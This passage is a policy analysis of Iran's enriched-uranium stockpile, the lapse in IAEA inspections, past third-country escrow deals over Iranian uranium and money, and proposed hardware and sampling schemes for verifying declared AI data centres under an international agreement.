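The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, but 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material. The agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from Iran's information and the plants' past output.

For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, could be enough for a first bomb. The 60% stock contained about 0.6 × 440.9, or 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. The 8 unverified kilograms contained less than 5 kilograms of it, so they hardly affect the total. The estimate was good when the bombing started, but nobody outside Iran can say how much of the stock survived or where it is now. Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed much of it was in the Isfahan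 tunnels.

The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, because a country could turn it into a weapon quickly. By mid-November 2026 it had missed 17 months of checks. This gap is more dangerous because the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has. The strikes wrecked the known plants, but by common outside estimates a single cascade of about 170 of Iran's better centrifuges could enrich enough of the 60% uranium for one bomb in roughly a month. Such a cascade would fit in a fairly small building.

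### Whether inspections could guide the next attack

Iran's mission in Vienna argued on 18 November that inspectors would gather information its enemies could use to bomb it again, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial that rejects the argument. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that blaming Iran for the lack of inspections reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

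No public evidence shows that inspectors' data was used to target the bombs, but an attacker could benefit from inspections without any spying. If inspectors found 200 kilograms of uranium in one tunnel and none in another, the agency would report this to its board, which includes the United States. The reports are confidential at first, but journalists usually see them within hours.

Iran had complained about the handling of its secrets before the war. After an inspection at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took several pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna. The IAEA called this an oversight, returned the pages within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran barred both inspectors. The United States bombed Fordow about a month after the inspection. Nothing connects the pages with the attack, but the episode did not help the agency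 defend its handling of Iran's secrets.

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation". Grossi repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear plants, and he reminded the board of resolutions that call such attacks a violation of international law. Iran wants an explicit condemnation of the United States and Israel. The agency maintains that the safeguards agreement has no clause allowing a state to suspend it, whatever others have done. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board there was "no current technical reason" for keeping inspectors out. The United States, unlike Germany, had itself bombed the sites.

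Inspectors were visiting Iran's plants almost daily until the bombing began, which makes it hard to accept the claim in the *Jewish Press* editorial that transparency is the surest protection against attack. Secrecy has not protected Iran either, and uncertainty about the uranium gives its enemies another reason to strike.

Iran's security argument is a good reason to negotiate over what inspectors publish and when they visit, but a much weaker reason to disclose nothing about the material. Iran has also refused access to undamaged sites whose location is well known, such as the Tehran research reactor. Yet it let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026, after attacks that by its own account had hit the site four times in March and April. Physical danger therefore can't be the whole explanation. Bushehr has no highly enriched uranium, so Iran loses little by opening it. Iran may be protecting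 its remaining uranium from bombs, keeping it as a bargaining chip, hiding work on a weapon, or doing more than one of these.

### Unverified is not the same as diverted

Diversion means taking declared nuclear material out of peaceful use. In November 2026 the IAEA could not conclude that no diversion had taken place, which is different from finding that one had. The agency would have had to report the same thing even if every cylinder of uranium were still in the tunnels. Tabnak correctly made this point to its Iranian readers.

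The referral to the Security Council doesn't prove diversion either, because Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows the board to act when the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. This rule is reasonable, because otherwise a host could escape all consequences by keeping inspectors out, but it means the board can refer a country that has diverted nothing.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is some evidence of diversion, but much weaker than it would be in peacetime, because after two bombing campaigns a country that had diverted nothing might well refuse too. The truck traffic at the tunnels is also ambiguous, since Iran would need trucks whether it was removing uranium, clearing rubble or blocking the entrances against another attack.

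Inspectors could settle much of this if Iran let them weigh the cylinders and sample the contents. A total close to 440.9 kilograms would show that Iran had diverted little or none of the 60% stock. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because Iran could say that the missing uranium was under collapsed rock or had escaped from cylinders broken in the bombing. Inspectors would then have to dig for it, as they once dug for missile engines in Iraq, and they would need Iran's permission to do so.

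## Iran's uranium and money: custody by a third country

Inspectors would not need Iran's permission to weigh Iranian uranium stored in Turkey or Russia. Iran also has money abroad that American sanctions stop it from spending. Since 1981, other countries have held Iran's uranium or money, or offered to, as part of a bargain between Iran and the United States. Of five such attempts, only those of 1981 and 2015 delivered what the two sides had agreed.

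### Fifty-two hostages and $7.955 billion

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later President Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks, including their overseas branches. By the end of 1980 Iran was willing to free its 52 remaining hostages and the United States was willing to return much of the money, but neither trusted the other enough to go first.

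Algeria acted as the intermediary. Its terms, known as the Algiers Accords, appear in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), which each government separately told Algeria it accepted. They set out this sequence:

1. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sends Iranian gold, securities and cash to the Bank of England, which holds them in accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank.
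2. Once the total reaches $7.955 billion, including about 1.63 million ounces of gold, Algeria's central bank notifies both governments.
3. Iran immediately lets the hostages leave.
4. Algeria's government certifies in writing that all 52 have safely left Iran.
5. Algeria's central bank orders the Bank of England to pay out.

Until Algeria certified the departure, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, and the money would go back to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran would still be paid. The United States could therefore recover the deposit if Iran stalled, but not if the hostages were already leaving.

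According to an award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), the United States had the assets moved into escrow on 20 January 1981. The hostages flew out of Tehran the same day on an Algerian airliner. The American government had already given Algeria a list of their names, so Algeria could check the departure by counting passengers on its own plane.

Iran received only $2.87 billion, or 36% of the money, straight away. The Bank of England was to send $3.667 billion back to New York to repay loans from American and other banks, and keep $1.418 billion for debts still in dispute.

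Algeria risked its reputation more than its money. The agreement preserved its central bank's legal immunity, so the bank would have been hard to sue. But Algeria would have ruined its standing in Washington by issuing a false certificate, or in Tehran by withholding a true one. Britain's alliance with the United States might have worried Iran, but the Bank of England took its instructions from Algeria and held most of the money only briefly. London also had an international banking business to protect.

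Iranian deposits inside the United States moved more slowly. Half of that money went to Iran and half into a security account, up to $1 billion, to pay American claims against Iran. A nine-member tribunal in The Hague decided the claims. Each government appointed three members, and those six chose the other three. The two governments chose the Dutch central bank to hold the account, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981).

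Iran also promised to top up the security account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account fell below that in 1992, and Iran did not top it up. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its promise. The money already deposited had paid American claimants without any further decision by Iran, but each top-up required a new decision.

### Reactor fuel for 1,200 kilograms of uranium

In 2009 a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes was running out of fuel, which has to be enriched to about 20%. That October the United States, France, Russia and the IAEA, together called the Vienna Group, proposed a swap. Iran would send Russia 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium in a single batch by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into fuel. If Iran had instead enriched the 1,200 kilograms to weapons grade, it would have had about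 enough for one bomb.

Iran seemed to agree, then backed away. A critic quoted by the Arms Control Association warned that "the hard work of thousands of scientists would be ruined". *Iran Update* (2009), published by the British-American research group BASIC, noted that earlier nuclear deals with France and Russia had collapsed or fallen far behind schedule, so Iran had some reason to fear losing its uranium and getting no fuel. It demanded "100 percent guarantees" and suggested either swapping uranium for fuel in small batches or exchanging the two simultaneously on Iranian soil.

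President Obama explained the problem with a simultaneous swap in an April 2010 letter to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The fuel would take a year to make, and Iran's uranium would stay in Iran during that time. Obama urged Brazil to promote an earlier IAEA proposal, under which Turkey would hold the uranium in escrow and return it if the fuel never came. MR Online, the website of an American socialist magazine, quotes the letter at length.

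On 17 May 2010, Brazil and Turkey obtained Iran's signature on the *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010), usually called the Tehran Declaration. Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of uranium in Turkey within a month of a final agreement. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and Iran and the IAEA could both post observers. The Vienna Group would deliver 120 kilograms of fuel within a year. If the terms were "not respected", Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

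The declaration named nobody to decide whether the terms had been respected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Proposed LEU deal* (2010) pointed out that this left the decision to Iran alone. The paper added that the French manufacturer needed two years to make fuel that was due in one, so Iran would probably have had grounds to recall its uranium after twelve months. Turkey risked its NATO alliance if it returned the uranium on a pretext and its good relations with Iran if it refused, but it had promised in the declaration to return the uranium if Iran judged that the terms had been broken.

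The Vienna Group also objected to the word "property". MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith* answers that a depositor normally owns what it places in escrow until the other side has performed. This is a good answer, because the gold held in London in 1981 also belonged to Iran. The article is less convincing when it treats the return clause as an ordinary escrow term, because in 1981 Algeria, not Iran, certified the event that released the money.

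By then the deposit was also worth less to the West. In October 2009 Iran had about 1,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, according to the French government. Removing 1,200 kilograms would have left 400, a third of what Iran needed for a bomb. By 1 May 2010 Iran had 2,427 kilograms, according to an IAEA report cited in Crail's *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion*. Removing 1,200 kilograms would then have left 1,227, enough for a bomb.

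Those figures imply that Iran was making roughly 120 kilograms a month and could replace the deposit in about ten months. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2009) reported that the IAEA and outside researchers had estimated about a year. Even under the original offer, Iran would again have had enough uranium for a bomb after about seven months, before any fuel was ready. An offer written as three-quarters of the stock would have kept up with production somewhat better, since by May it would have required about 1,820 kilograms.

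Iran had also started enriching uranium to 20% itself in February 2010. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its atomic energy organisation, said at the time that Iran would stop if the West supplied the fuel. Crail reports in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that on the day of the Tehran Declaration, Salehi said enrichment would continue regardless. Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, complained that nobody had told him continued enrichment would make the deal fail. American officials replied that they had raised it, and that Obama's letter was never meant as a complete list of terms.

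Brazil's grievance was fair, because Obama wrote his letter more than two months after the new enrichment began, and Brazil and Turkey had secured the main thing he asked for. But Washington was also right that the swap no longer served its purpose. American officials thought Iran had signed only to avoid new sanctions. The Security Council adopted the sanctions anyway on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. Iran postponed further talks as "punishment", and the uranium was never sent abroad under the deal.

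The dispute made it harder for the intermediaries to look impartial. Diehl, a researcher at the James Martin Center, writes that Brazil hoped to sell Iran ethanol and help modernise its oil industry. Some of Lula's critics in Brazil thought that by siding with Iran he had missed the chance to appear neutral.

### Eleven tonnes to Russia

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, a ship left Iran for Russia on 28 December 2015 with about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. The deal capped Iran's enriched uranium stock at around 2% of its previous level. The IAEA checked what remained, and on 16 January 2016 it certified that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required. This certification triggered the lifting of sanctions.

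Russia kept the uranium for good, which made the arrangement closer to a sale than to escrow. Neither side had to worry about when or to whom Russia would hand it over. If Russia had secretly sent it back, inspectors in Iran would have had a good chance of finding it, and Russia would have wrecked a deal it had helped to negotiate.

The shipment kept Iran's stock of enriched uranium within the deal's limit for about three and a half years, until Iran deliberately exceeded the limit in July 2019. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran could not get the shipped uranium back, so it made more. It could do this because it had kept thousands of centrifuges, whereas Syria had to destroy its declared production equipment as well as ship its chemicals abroad. By June 2025 Iran's stock was nearly as large as the one it had shipped, and some of it was far more highly enriched.

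### Six billion dollars in Doha

In September 2023 Iran and the United States each released five prisoners. As part of the deal, the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to move from South Korea to banks in Qatar. The American prisoners left Tehran once Qatar had confirmed that the money had arrived, much as the hostages had left once the Bank of England had received the deposit.

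In 1981 the next step was to pay Iran, but in 2023 the money stayed in Doha. Iran could spend it only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, and the US Treasury monitored each purchase. On 7 October Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. Five days later American news organisations reported that the United States and Qatar had agreed to stop Iran from spending any of the money for the time being. Iran had already freed its prisoners, so it had nothing left to withhold in response.

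American officials had said from the beginning that they could stop the payments. The two governments never published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether blocking the money was a breach. But the prisoner exchange had no stated connection with Hamas, and American officials said at the time that they had no evidence that Iran had directed the attack. If the money could be blocked because of the attack, Iran could not have protected it by complying with the agreement.

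Qatar did not take the money for itself and has continued to carry messages between the two governments, but it was not a neutral custodian. Paying Iran against American wishes could have cut Qatari banks off from dollars and strained an alliance that includes the largest American air base in the Middle East. Refusing Iran lost Qatar some goodwill from a neighbour with which it shares a huge gas field, but almost any government in its position would have made the same choice.

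The money was still in dispute in 2026. The June memorandum on ending the war promised that Iran could use its frozen funds to pay anyone its central bank chose, according to the text in *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem). A plan reported three days after the signing would let Iran spend the $6 billion only on humanitarian goods, as in 2023, according to *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (The News International, 2026).

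On 29 June President Pezeshkian announced that Qatar would return $6 billion of the $12 billion it held. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Says Qatar to Release $6 Billion in Frozen Assets* (2026) noted that Qatar had not confirmed this. Pandey's *Iran Says $6 billion In Qatar Funds To Be Released* reported that American officials said that nothing had been unfrozen.

In October mediators from Qatar and Pakistan proposed a smaller deal, in which Iran would receive some of the interest on the $6 billion and admit the IAEA for one unannounced visit, according to Business Today's *US Iran breakthrough this week*. Neither government confirmed it. The proposal had some merit as a first stage because each side would have risked little. But in early November Iran was still demanding its frozen assets before it would negotiate, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*.

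Mediating had also become harder for Qatar. While its prime minister was trying to revive the talks, Iran summoned Qatar's chargé d'affaires over a joint Qatari-German statement that condemned Iranian attacks, according to Gulf News' *'Buried the head of the snake'*.

### Offers to take the highly enriched uranium

Russia has repeatedly offered to take Iran's highly enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. During a ceasefire in the spring of 2026, the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the company was ready to help. The Moscow Times reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said Washington had "no interest". President Trump wanted to bring what he called the "nuclear dust" to the United States instead. Iran's foreign ministry said its negotiators had not discussed sending the uranium anywhere.

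Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear adviser at the environmental group Bellona, told the newspaper that Russia was Iran's best choice because Iran trusts Russia more than it trusts Washington. Washington probably saw that trust as a drawback. If relations between Russia and the United States worsened, nobody could make Russia keep the uranium, and Russia's friendship with Iran would give it a reason to return the material. Shipping the uranium to the United States would remove that danger, but the United States is Iran's adversary and could not be a neutral custodian. Iran would be surrendering the material before receiving any payment.

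The short-lived June memorandum avoided the choice because Iran would dilute the uranium at home. The day after the signing, Grossi said he was ready to work out the steps, according to Daily Sabah's *IAEA offers help outlining concrete steps to enact US-Iran deal*. Diluting all 440.9 kilograms to 3.67% enrichment with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes. Iran would have to enrich that again to make a bomb, which takes time and centrifuges, but the uranium would still be in Iran.

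Iran has since hardened its refusal to export the uranium. Two senior Iranian sources said in May that the Supreme Leader had ordered it to stay in Iran. Mohsen Rezaei, the country's top security official, said in October that "not a single particle of enriched nuclear material will leave Iran," according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Head of Iran's Security Council Says Enriched Nuclear Materials Will Not Leave* (2026). In November he said Iran had told Moscow it would use the material itself, to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026).

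Iran has no nuclear-powered vessels, so it is unlikely to need the uranium as ship fuel soon. It more likely wants to keep the uranium for its bargaining value and because of how earlier exchanges went. Iran shipped out its uranium in 2015 and lost the sanctions relief in 2018. It freed the prisoners in 2023 and lost access to the money within a month. Iran's own conduct gives Washington grounds for distrust, but Iranian officials have good reason to expect that a payment promised for the uranium could stop once the uranium had left the country.

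### What makes a deposit safe

Four conditions account for most of the difference between the exchanges that worked and those that did not.

| | Someone measures the deposit | Little remains at home | Neither side can fake the release test | Neither side can command the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, 1981 | Yes, in dollars and ounces | Yes, all 52 hostages left | Yes, Algeria counted them out | Yes |
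| Turkey, 2010 | Planned | No, half the stock | No, Iran could declare a breach | No, Turkey had to obey Iran |
| Russia, 2015 | Yes | Yes, about 2%, but Iran could make more | Yes, the IAEA certified before sanctions ended | Yes, and Russia owed nothing back |
| Qatar, 2023 | Yes | Yes, but Iran could arrest others | No, Washington could object for outside reasons | No, Washington had too much influence |
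| Russia or the United States, 2026 | Not yet possible | Unknown | None agreed | Russia: yes. The United States is a party |

The first obstacle for the 2026 proposals would be measuring the uranium. Russia could weigh whatever it received, but a shortfall would be as hard to explain there as in the Isfahan tunnels. Gorchakov thought it would be harder to collect the uranium and establish how much the strikes had destroyed than to decide what to do with it afterwards.

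The stockpile left in Iran is reassuring only while it stays small, so a limit on it has to come with a limit on centrifuges and with inspectors who can count them. The 2015 deal had both, but Iran could abandon them while the shipped uranium remained in Russia. Custody therefore provided a delay as long as Iran would need to replace that uranium, which was useful but much less than permanent disarmament.

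The custodian's independence matters most when it has to give something back. Russia was friendlier to Iran than to the United States in 2015, but this did little harm because the uranium had a single destination and no return clause. Longer custody also leaves more time for a war or a new president to change a party's position. Most of the Algiers money spent less than a day in escrow, while the money in Doha was still there three years later.

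The Algiers design also had Britain hold the gold and Algeria decide who got it, so neither country could release it alone. A similar arrangement for Iran's uranium could have one country store it and the IAEA certify its weight and each step towards release. Iran's payment would need the same protection, in a bank that Washington could not order to block it. Such a bank is hard to find because the United States controls dollar payments.

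## Monitoring a declared AI data centre inside a rival state

Iran could ship its uranium abroad, but a country that agreed to limits on artificial intelligence would want to keep its data centres at home and running. A large data centre has 100,000 or more specialised chips, which may serve millions of customers and the country's armed forces. The monitor has to find out what those chips are doing while they run, inside a building that belongs to a rival.

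No two countries have yet agreed to such monitoring, though interest in it has grown. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds some of these tools.

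### What the monitor would check

Training builds an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request.

Amodo suggests three things a host might have to prove: that certain chips do only inference, that they serve a particular model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. The easiest check would be to give inspectors the weights and let them read the traffic, but no host would accept this from a rival. The weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns and may fit on a single disk, and the traffic contains customers' medical questions, business plans and perhaps military orders. As in warhead inspections, the monitor has to verify a claim about something it is not allowed to see.

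The host would give away less if a monitor asked only for totals, such as how much computing went into training or what share of the chips did inference. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, thinks this is too crude. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, his paper, lists rules that governments might want, such as allowing only approved models or banning certain uses, and totals reveal little about compliance with either. He wants evidence detailed enough to identify every run of a model, though he asks readers whether that is too ambitious.

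As in other verification regimes, the monitor has to check that the host's declaration is correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each check in two. To check correctness, the monitor has to confirm that the outputs of declared work came from the computation the host described, and that the model has the required properties. To check completeness, it has to confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work and that there are no hidden ones. Detecting hidden data centres requires different methods, which the draft treaties try to supply.

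### From a customer's request to a verdict

Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 specialists at a workshop in Berkeley, California, mostly agreed on the outline of a first system. The host would declare its workloads, and the monitor would check them using devices added to the existing data centre and a small checking cluster that lets very little information out.

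The system depends on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one comma in a long contract gives a completely different hash, but nobody can work out the contract from the hash. Cankaya's working paper sets out the steps:

1. The host keeps a manifest, a running declaration of what its chips did. An entry might state that the traffic between two moments was the answer to a particular request.
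2. Network taps on the cables between the chips and the outside world compute hashes of everything that passes.
3. The monitor receives and stores the hashes. The host stores the traffic itself.
4. Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the traffic behind them.
5. The host feeds that traffic into a sealed cluster of computers, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
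6. The cluster confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the declared model on the same request and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also checks that the model is on the approved list.
7. The cluster reports a pass, or identifies the hashes of the records that failed.

Suppose the host served a forbidden model on Tuesday and declared that it had served the approved one. When the cluster reruns the approved model, the output will differ from the recorded one. If the host writes a false record on Wednesday, it won't match the hash the host committed to on Tuesday, before it knew which records the monitor would ask for.

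A host fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce a record or produces one with the wrong hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the manifest may be false or some equipment may be faulty. Cankaya leaves the form of that investigation to negotiators. This is a large gap, since disputes over what inspectors could do next ended the arrangements in both Iraq and North Korea.

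A hash, like the IAEA's seal on Iran's camera recordings, reveals any alteration but can't stop the host from withholding or deleting the record. Unlike Iran, however, the host has to answer challenges every day, so inspectors would learn of a refusal at once rather than after months of negotiation.

The monitor can also recheck old records. If better screening software appears in two years, the cluster can run it on today's traffic, provided the host is still required to keep that traffic. A host that wants to cheat therefore has to consider that it could be caught later by tests that don't exist yet.

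Network taps are a mature technology. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic, though it isn't defending them against a hostile government. For inference, Cankaya would put taps around groups of a few hundred chips, because most of the heavy traffic then stays inside each group. Training is harder to monitor because chips in a large run constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so the taps would have to enclose the whole run or handle much faster cables. He thinks governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

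### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take a second data centre, so the monitor checks a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, a random challenge misses with probability 1 − p, and k challenges all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 challenges, the chance that all of them miss the false records is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the monitor has a 96% chance of catching the host. The chance of detection is 63% with 1,000 challenges and almost 100% with 10,000. Under the deterrence condition used for nuclear inspections, a 96% chance of detection deters any host that values the breach at less than 24 times the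 penalty.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a site that produces a billion records a day needs no more challenges than one that produces a million. This makes the method practical.

Smaller violations take far more challenges to detect. If one record in a million is false, the monitor needs about 3.2 million challenges to catch one with the same confidence. Sampling therefore works well for finding a host that serves a forbidden model to thousands of users, but not for finding a single forbidden answer. As in Syria, a very small undeclared share can do great harm.

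The calculation also assumes that every check gives the right result. If the cluster detects only half of the false records it examines, the 96% falls to 80%. False alarms may be more troublesome. If 0.1% of honest records fail because of faults, 3,200 challenges at an honest site have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. Faults are common in large data centres. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day among 200,000 chips, based on published experience with an earlier training run.

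More challenges would help the monitor tell cheating from breakdowns. Suppose both sides know from earlier tests that 0.1% of honest records fail, and the host falsifies another 0.1%. In a sample of 3,200, the monitor should expect about six failures instead of three, which could easily be bad luck. In a sample of 100,000, it should expect about 200 instead of 100, a difference too large to be chance. But the two governments would have to agree on the normal failure rate beforehand, and a dishonest host would want to set it high.

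Above all, the formula covers only traffic that goes through a tap. Every cable that carries information needs one, and someone has to watch the site to make sure that no other connection exists. Otherwise, even a perfectly random sample comes only from records that the host has selected, much as Dresher feared in 1962. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters and any equipment they touch. His sensors would also detect radio and sound signals, and would send the monitor only an alarm. Cryptography reduces what the monitor needs to read, but the host still has to let guards or cameras stay in the building.

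Taps at the edge of a site make undeclared work on its chips less useful but don't prevent it. The host can't easily get a large result, such as the weights of a new model, out of the building without leaving a record. Inspectors need other safeguards inside the site against undeclared work that is valuable even if only a tiny result leaves.

### A gateway with no shared processor

As with warhead detectors, neither side would trust a tap that the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway design, published in June 2026, therefore gives each processor to one side, much as Simmons gave each party its own box, and lets the other side check the processor's output.

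The monitor's processor computes the hashes and sends them out through an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that the light divides between them. One branch carries the hashes towards the monitor and the other carries a copy to the host. The host has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

The monitor's processor might still leak information through the exact timing of its signals, so a device belonging to the host receives the hashes and resends them at a pace the host controls. The host could alter the hashes at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy to the monitor's equipment for comparison. The glass is the only part that both sides have to trust, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

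In ordinary traffic, each packet has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely and could use to hide messages. Simmons had the same worry about digital signatures. The gateway also overwrites these fields and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. The new values can't be predictable, because outsiders could then hijack connections, and neither side would let the other choose them.

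The two sides therefore generate a random number together. Suppose the host's device picks 0110 and the monitor's picks 1011. Each commits to its number in sealed form before either reveals it. The gateway then writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

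Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity would send around 80 gigabytes of traffic a second, or 7 petabytes a day. They think storing it would be a negligible part of a data centre's cost, and they expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Researchers have already built network switches that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, but nobody has built the complete gateway or tested it against attack.

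### Trusting a rival's chips

The AI chips could report what they are running, which would make much of this equipment unnecessary. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, offer confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected area that even its owner can't read, and uses a secret key to sign a statement of what it has loaded. A monitor could check the signature remotely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as one of two workable routes, with the advantage that many data centres already have the chips. The other route uses network equipment to compute hashes of the traffic, as the gateway does.

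The signature can be trusted only if the chip and its key are secure. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements, and the manufacturer might have built in a weakness. An American monitor would have little reason to trust a Chinese chip inside a Chinese data centre, and China would have similar doubts about an American chip. Inspection can't settle the matter, because nobody can check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. Cankaya also cites research showing that a manufacturer can alter a circuit in ways that even an electron microscope can hardly detect, so the random dismantling proposed for warhead detectors would be little help.

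New security features would also take years to design and spread through the world's data centres. Harack and colleagues think separate devices might be ready in as little as several months of concentrated work. Such devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides can make separately or together.

The sealed cluster still needs fast chips to rerun large models. Cankaya would let each side use ordinary AI chips there without trusting them. A small, simple computer sends the fast chip the customer's request but not the recorded answer, then compares the chip's output with that answer. A rigged chip never receives the recorded answer, so it can only produce a match by doing the computation correctly.

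Chip signatures may be good enough between allies, or between a company and its own government. They would be useful additional evidence between the United States and China, but basing an agreement on them would be unwise.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods with different weaknesses. They propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

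| Layer | Evidence it would give | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Neither side trusts the other's suppliers, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, to compare with the declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the site's total activity | They need a trusted cluster for reruns |
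| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and computer espionage | Other countries can't easily check it |

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that measuring power use alone puts only a weak limit on hidden computation.

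The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, so governments could use them first. Their value is hard to estimate. If each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a breach, together they would have a 66% chance. But they aren't fully independent, because a secret known only to ten loyal officials is hard to uncover by any of these methods. A single defection can still matter a great deal, as Hussein Kamel's did in Iraq.

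Inspectors could also enforce some rules by simple physical means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. A slow link can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train a big model together. Inspectors would have to see the wiring, but not the code or the weights. The paper also argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology, although a suspicious host is least willing to grant such access.

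### A data centre guarded by two rivals

The sealed cluster is the only place that holds both the host's secrets and the monitor's equipment. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and researchers disagree about where to put them.

Cankaya would build the verification cluster inside the host's data centre, so that secret data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The cluster would contain at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Every set would receive the same records, and no verdict would leave the cluster unless their results matched. The cluster might fit into three server racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than the rest of the building. It would need that protection because the monitor's computers would work directly on the host's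 weights and customer data, and even a leak of a few bits could matter.

Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. It would ideally stand in a country not closely aligned with either side, under the control of that country or an international body. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or even destroy the memory if it feared someone was about to seize its data. The host country could still storm the building or block staff and equipment from reaching it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest several such centres, so that no one country could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

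Harack and colleagues also consider letting people judge cases that software can't decide. Each assessor would report only yes or no on each case. Assessors' memories can't be wiped like a computer's, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In the extreme case, they would live at an isolated site, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

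A neutral site protects the monitor better, because the host can't simply cut the power, but it requires the host to send its most valuable data abroad. A thief could copy the model weights, so unlike with stolen uranium, nothing would be missing from the host's stocks, and returning the copy would not undo the theft. Rivals will therefore probably find it easier to accept a cluster on the host's own territory, at least at first.

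The right to wipe the memory protects secrets, but it also lets either side stop the checking at any time. The evidence would survive, since the host would still have its traffic and the monitor would still have its hashes. A new cluster could resume the reruns if the host cooperated. However, a neutral centre used only for checking holds nothing that the host would miss, so the host loses little by withdrawing. Harack and colleagues suggest that countries could gradually move some of their working AI chips to neutral centres as well. A country that broke the agreement would then risk losing those chips.

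### Reruns that do not quite match

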